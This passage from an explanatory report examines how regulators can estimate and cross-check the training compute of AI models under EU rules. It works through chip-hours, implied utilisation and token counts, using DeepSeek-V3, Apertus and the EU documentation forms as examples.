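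The European Commission avoided these problems in its image diffusion example by estimating compute from chip-hours. The same method works for video generators whose developers publish chip-hours but no usable token count. ByteDance reports in *Seaweed-7B* (2025) that it trained a model of about 7 billion parameters using 665,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. For another model trained on H100s, the Commission assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, without specifying which kind of utilisation it meant. These values give an estimate of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Seaweed-7B, about 12 times the criterion for general-purpose models. The estimate would remain above the criterion even at 5% utilisation.

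A survey, *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), lists a much larger project, NVIDIA's Cosmos, at roughly 20 million H100 hours and more than 20 million hours of raw video. The same assumptions give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold for systemic risk. The chip-hours probably cover several models, so the compute for any one of them could be much lower. That compute can't be calculated from the hours of video without also knowing how much of the footage the developers kept, how many frames they sampled, and how often the models trained on each clip.

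## Checking a reported count against hardware records

Chip-hours can also help check a token count that a developer has reported. Anyone who knows how many chips the developer used and how long they ran can use the reported count to work out how efficiently the chips must have worked. If the count leaves out most of the tokens, the chips will appear implausibly slow.

### The utilisation that a token count implies

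The hardware-based estimate multiplies chip-seconds (the number of chips times the running time) by peak speed and utilisation. Setting it equal to 6PD and solving for utilisation gives

implied utilisation = 6 × P × D ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed).

This is a model utilisation, since 6PD leaves out recomputation.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, suits this check because DeepSeek published all the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. The chips were H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower connections between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware, gives a speed of 4.32 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or 43.73% of the 16-bit peak, so the peak is about 9.9 × 10^14.

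- Operations the model required: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Operations at full speed: 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- Implied utilisation: 3.3 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 35%

According to Erben and colleagues, language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. DeepSeek's figures are therefore plausible. The table shows what the same chip-hours would imply if DeepSeek had reported fewer tokens. The lower counts, including the one for padding, are hypothetical. DeepSeek packed its documents, so it should have had very little padding.

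| Tokens reported | 6PD | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion, the real figure | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| 13.3 trillion, leaving out 10% padding | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 31% |
| 7.4 trillion, half | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% |
| 3.7 trillion, a quarter | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 9% |

If a developer trained on its data for four passes but counted the tokens from only one, the reported count would imply that its chips ran at 9% of their peak speed, which is low enough to need an explanation. Leaving padding tokens out of the count would barely change the implied speed.

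### How large an undercount can pass

If a developer reports one token for every k that a run processed, the implied utilisation is the true utilisation divided by k. An undercount could go unnoticed as long as the implied figure stays at 20% or above, where it still looks normal. Higher true utilisation leaves room for a larger undercount, so the check is weakest for the developers with the best engineering. A run at 60% could be undercounted by a factor of up to 3 without falling below 20%, while a run at 35% could be undercounted by a factor of up to 1.75.

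Comparing a run with similar ones narrows the range of plausible utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a model utilisation of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips. If the developer of a similar dense model on the same chips reported only half the tokens it trained on, the implied utilisation would be around 20%, which is within the usual range but suspiciously low compared with Llama 3.1.

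However, a low figure can have causes that have nothing to do with the token count.

Doubling the assumed peak speed of a chip halves the implied utilisation, just as halving the token count does, so a regulator has to settle the precision before making any comparison. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit precision, which stores each number in fewer digits and roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3's utilisation is about 17%, which is below the usual range although no tokens are missing. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23% for the same run because it assumes a slower version of the H800 than the one *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes.

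6PD omits attention, so on long sequences it can make a complete token count look too low. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000. These steps took 119,000 chip-hours and, going by the batch sizes in the technical report, processed about 126 billion tokens. With 6PD, the implied utilisation is under 7%, low enough to suggest that the company reported only a fraction of the tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the data needed to add attention. It reports one speed that includes the whole grid of attention scores and another that includes only the half a next-token predictor needs. The difference between them puts that half at about 3 × 10^10 operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Attention per token grows in proportion to sequence length, so it is 8 times as large in the first stage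 and 32 times as large in the second. Adding it raises the utilisation to about 25%.

Utilisation calculated from chip-hours depends on which hours the developer counts. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and around 6 million chip-hours. The chips have about the same peak speed as an H100, so utilisation was about 32%. But the 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and model loading time. The report also gives a realistic schedule that allows for such overheads, which is 90 days on 4,096 chips. That comes to 8.8 million chip-hours and would lower utilisation to 21%. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) gives "over 6 million GPU hours" for the real run, spread over roughly three months. On these figures, a developer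 that reports only productive hours will appear about one and a half times as efficient as one that reports all the hours it reserved.

### When the check is circular

The calculation works only if the chip-hours and the token count come from separate records. Often they don't.

Take the hypothetical developer that makes four passes over 4 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the run would need about 6.7 million chip-hours. If the developer counts only distinct tokens, 6PD gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^24. A regulator might ask for a hardware-based estimate as a check, and the developer would normally work out its utilisation from tokens per second. If it divides the 4 trillion distinct tokens by the running time, it gets a quarter of the true speed and a utilisation of 10%. The hardware-based estimate is then

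6.7 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 10% ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two methods give the same estimate, which is wrong by a factor of four. The only visible sign of the error is the 10% utilisation, so a regulator has to see the utilisation as well as the final estimate. Even seeing the utilisation wouldn't help if its true value were 60% and the undercount were threefold.

Reported chip-hours can also depend on the token count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, gives exactly the 2.664 million hours reported for pretraining. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a measured rate by the token count instead of adding up its logs. If so, a smaller token count would have produced proportionally fewer hours, and the implied utilisation would have been 35% whatever count DeepSeek reported.

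Erben and colleagues suggest energy use as another way to infer chip-hours. This works if the energy figure comes from a meter. The Apertus developers calculated theirs by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts, so converting it back would only recover the chip-hours they started with. Those might not be the hours actually used, because the 5 gigawatt-hours they give for pretraining correspond to the 8.8 million chip-hours of the planned schedule, while the main run used around 6 million.

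### Records that break the circle

A regulator needs at least one record of how much the model processed that doesn't start from the developer's reported token total.

Steps, batch size and sequence length are the simplest records to use, since multiplying them gives the number of token positions processed, including repeats and padding. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports a step time of 19.926 seconds, from a test that compared two network designs while training the model on 2,048 chips. That allows about 4,336 steps a day. For most of pretraining, each step used 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 62.9 million tokens. Multiplying the two gives 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the paper's figure, so DeepSeek's "tokens per day" counts every position in the batch.

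At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days. On 2,048 chips, that is just under 2.7 million chip-hours, which agrees with the reported total and with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. Training on 3.7 trillion tokens would take only two weeks. To hide three-quarters of its tokens, the company would also have had to misstate the length of the run, the step time, the batch size or the number of chips.

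The check needs a record of the batch size at every step, because developers often change it during training. DeepSeek started with 3,072 sequences per batch and reached 15,360 only after 469 billion tokens. Multiplying the total number of steps by the final batch size would overstate the token count by 2–3%.

A training schedule can confirm a reported token total. DeepSeek kept the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, constant until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens. It then lowered the rate over the next 4.3 trillion and held it at low levels for the last 500 billion. These stages add up to 14.8 trillion tokens processed. DeepSeek gives the same number for the size of its dataset, so the model made about one pass through the data, and "trained on 14.8 trillion tokens" describes both the dataset's size and the number of tokens processed.

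Data-loader logs record which examples the model received at each step. They are the best evidence on repeats and padding, because a regulator can use them to count how often each document appears and how many slots in each batch hold real tokens. A regulator can't tell from the number of steps alone whether training made four passes over 4 trillion tokens or one pass over 16 trillion, although the compute is the same in both cases.

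Profilers and hardware counters record operations directly. A developer can profile one training step and multiply by the number of steps, without using a token count. The result may include recomputation, which the developer must subtract before comparing the total with 6PD.

Missing records make compute estimates uncertain even when a developer is fairly open. DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model called R1, and Epoch AI estimated that the first phase took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Published graphs showed the number of training steps and the average answer length, but the number of questions per step was unknown. Epoch AI assumed 1,024, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and noted that 512 was also plausible, which would halve the estimate.

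All of these records come from the developer, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing disclosures can't rule out fraud. A regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to do that. Cloud companies could supply chip-hours from their billing data, so that at least one input came from outside the developer. But some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the cloud company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

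### How far honest estimates differ

Even when developers report honestly, the two methods rarely give the same answer. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The typical gap is therefore larger than the Commission's 30% margin. A twofold gap is within one standard deviation of the average, so the comparison would not reliably identify a developer that trained for two passes and reported one. Some of the agreement between the two estimates may also be circular, because any developer that calculated its utilisation from tokens per second used the same token count in both.

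Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or dataset size. They nevertheless propose that developers report both estimates, so that regulators can look for discrepancies. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, while a smaller one could prompt closer examination. Counting only one pass out of 164, as in the Commission's example of Model G, would exceed that threshold, but counting one out of four would not.

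For very large runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster, because hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Averages are reasonable for running time and the number of chips, but riskier for utilisation, because an average does not show whether the developer calculated it from a narrowed token count.

Their method for combining the two estimates has a more serious flaw. They would compare the threshold with the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. (Their annex says harmonic mean instead, which gives an even lower result when the estimates differ.) Suppose a model took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, its hardware-based estimate is correct, and its developer counted only a quarter of the tokens in 6PD. The architecture-based estimate is then 4.75 × 10^24 and the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the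 European threshold. Averaging makes sense when both estimates are made in good faith and have random errors, but here it would benefit a developer that undercounts. A regulator should first ask why the figures differ, and rely on the hardware-based one if the developer has no good answer.

### What providers file in the EU

The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, has fields for nearly everything the implied-utilisation test needs.

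| Field | Minimum precision for the AI Office | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data, with the unit defined | Two significant figures | D, if the model made one pass |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | P, for dense models only |
| Chip-days, by type of chip | One significant figure | Chip-seconds and peak speed |
| Training compute, with the method used | Two significant figures | The figure to check |
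| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | A second route to chip-hours, if metered |

The definition of the unit is useful because providers may count tokens, documents, images, frames or hours of video. The size field covers the data, though, and not how often the model processed it. The hypothetical four-pass developer could correctly enter 4 trillion. If it also calculated its compute correctly, a regulator could recover the average number of passes for a dense model:

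implied passes = reported compute ÷ (6 × P × data size) = 9.6 × 10^24 ÷ 2.4 × 10^24 = 4.

If the developer had also used distinct tokens to calculate compute, the answer would be 1, and only the chip-days would reveal the problem. The form's sample description of a training process mentions "a single epoch" of pretraining and ten epochs of later training, so a provider that follows the sample will state its number of passes in words, but no field requires it.

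Two other features of the form make the check less reliable. The form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, using the total would give an impossible utilisation of more than 600%. A regulator would have to find the active number in the model's design description or ask for it. The form also gives chip-days to only one significant figure, so anything from 95,000 to 149,000 becomes 1 × 10^5. At the upper end, this rounding would raise the implied utilisation by about half.

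The form isn't public, and neither is providers' other technical documentation. National authorities get less precise figures than the AI Office does, with compute given only to its order of magnitude.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a separate summary of training data that providers must publish. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it contains little that is relevant to compute. For text, providers choose one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so for a model with 100 billion parameters trained for one pass over the data, it corresponds to between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

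The European Commission asks providers for the size of their data after processing and before training, so the figure excludes repeats during training. Providers may leave out datasets that change over time and don't have to explain how they split text into tokens. The ranges for images are in pictures, and those for audio and video are in hours, so a reader would also have to guess how many tokens each picture or hour became.

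### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives more detail than the template requires, but not enough to estimate training compute. It covers Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For text, the institute chose the range above 10 trillion tokens, added that the amount was 17 trillion, and named the tokenizer. For images and audio, it gave only ranges of 1 million to 1 billion images and 10,000 to 1 million hours. The summary doesn't include the number of passes over the data, the chip-hours or the training compute.

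With 17 trillion tokens, 6PD gives about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model, which is below the European threshold. Its training compute would exceed the threshold if it made more than about 1.4 passes over those tokens on average, and nothing in the summary rules that out.

According to the developers' technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the new models continued the training of earlier ones, and the logged part of this stage took about 1.5 million chip-hours for the larger model. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 5.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. Processing 17 trillion tokens would have required 134% of that, which is impossible. For the smaller model's 225,000 chip-hours, the same calculation gives 102%.

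The reported 17 trillion tokens must therefore cover more than the logged stage. The log omits some phases, but at the original run's efficiency, training on 17 trillion tokens would have taken more than 6 million hours. The count most likely includes the data used to train the original Apertus. Adding that model's 6 million hours lowers the implied utilisation to a plausible 27%.

It is unclear whether the 17 trillion tokens include repeats. The original run processed 15 trillion tokens, and at the same speed another 1.5 million hours would add nearly 4 trillion, making almost 19 trillion. The difference from 17 trillion could be image and audio tokens, which the Swiss National AI Institute reported separately. It could also be text that the developers used in both versions, since the institute lists six datasets that both share. Counting only scored tokens would lower the total by just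 2%, because the developers left about one token in 50 unscored to stop the model from memorising passages.

The compute estimate also depends on which chip-hours are counted. In the technical report, the logged training of both models adds up to about 2 million chip-hours, whereas the supercomputing centre allocated 9 million over the whole project. An estimate based only on the allocation would overstate the compute for this stage several times over.

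### The dispute over DeepSeek

Neither the technical papers on DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus nor the study by Erben and colleagues documents a developer narrowing its token count to report less compute. Such a case could easily go unnoticed because the most detailed filings are confidential and the public ones are coarse.

The closest public dispute was about training cost. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some observers suspected that the company had understated it. Epoch AI examined the claim with the implied-utilisation test and found the 23% utilisation surprisingly low, which made the reported cost seem high.

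The network was the likely explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised parts of the model, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that if everything had gone over the slower links between machines, sending the tokens in the forward computation alone could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. Returning the results and running the backward computation would have made that several times longer, and DeepSeek had to put a lot of work into overlapping the transfers with calculation.

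Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reported costs. It accepted the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens because other models of that size had used similar amounts. It then multiplied this figure by DeepSeek's chip-hours per trillion tokens to get the total chip-hours, so its calculation would have produced 23% hardware utilization for any token count.
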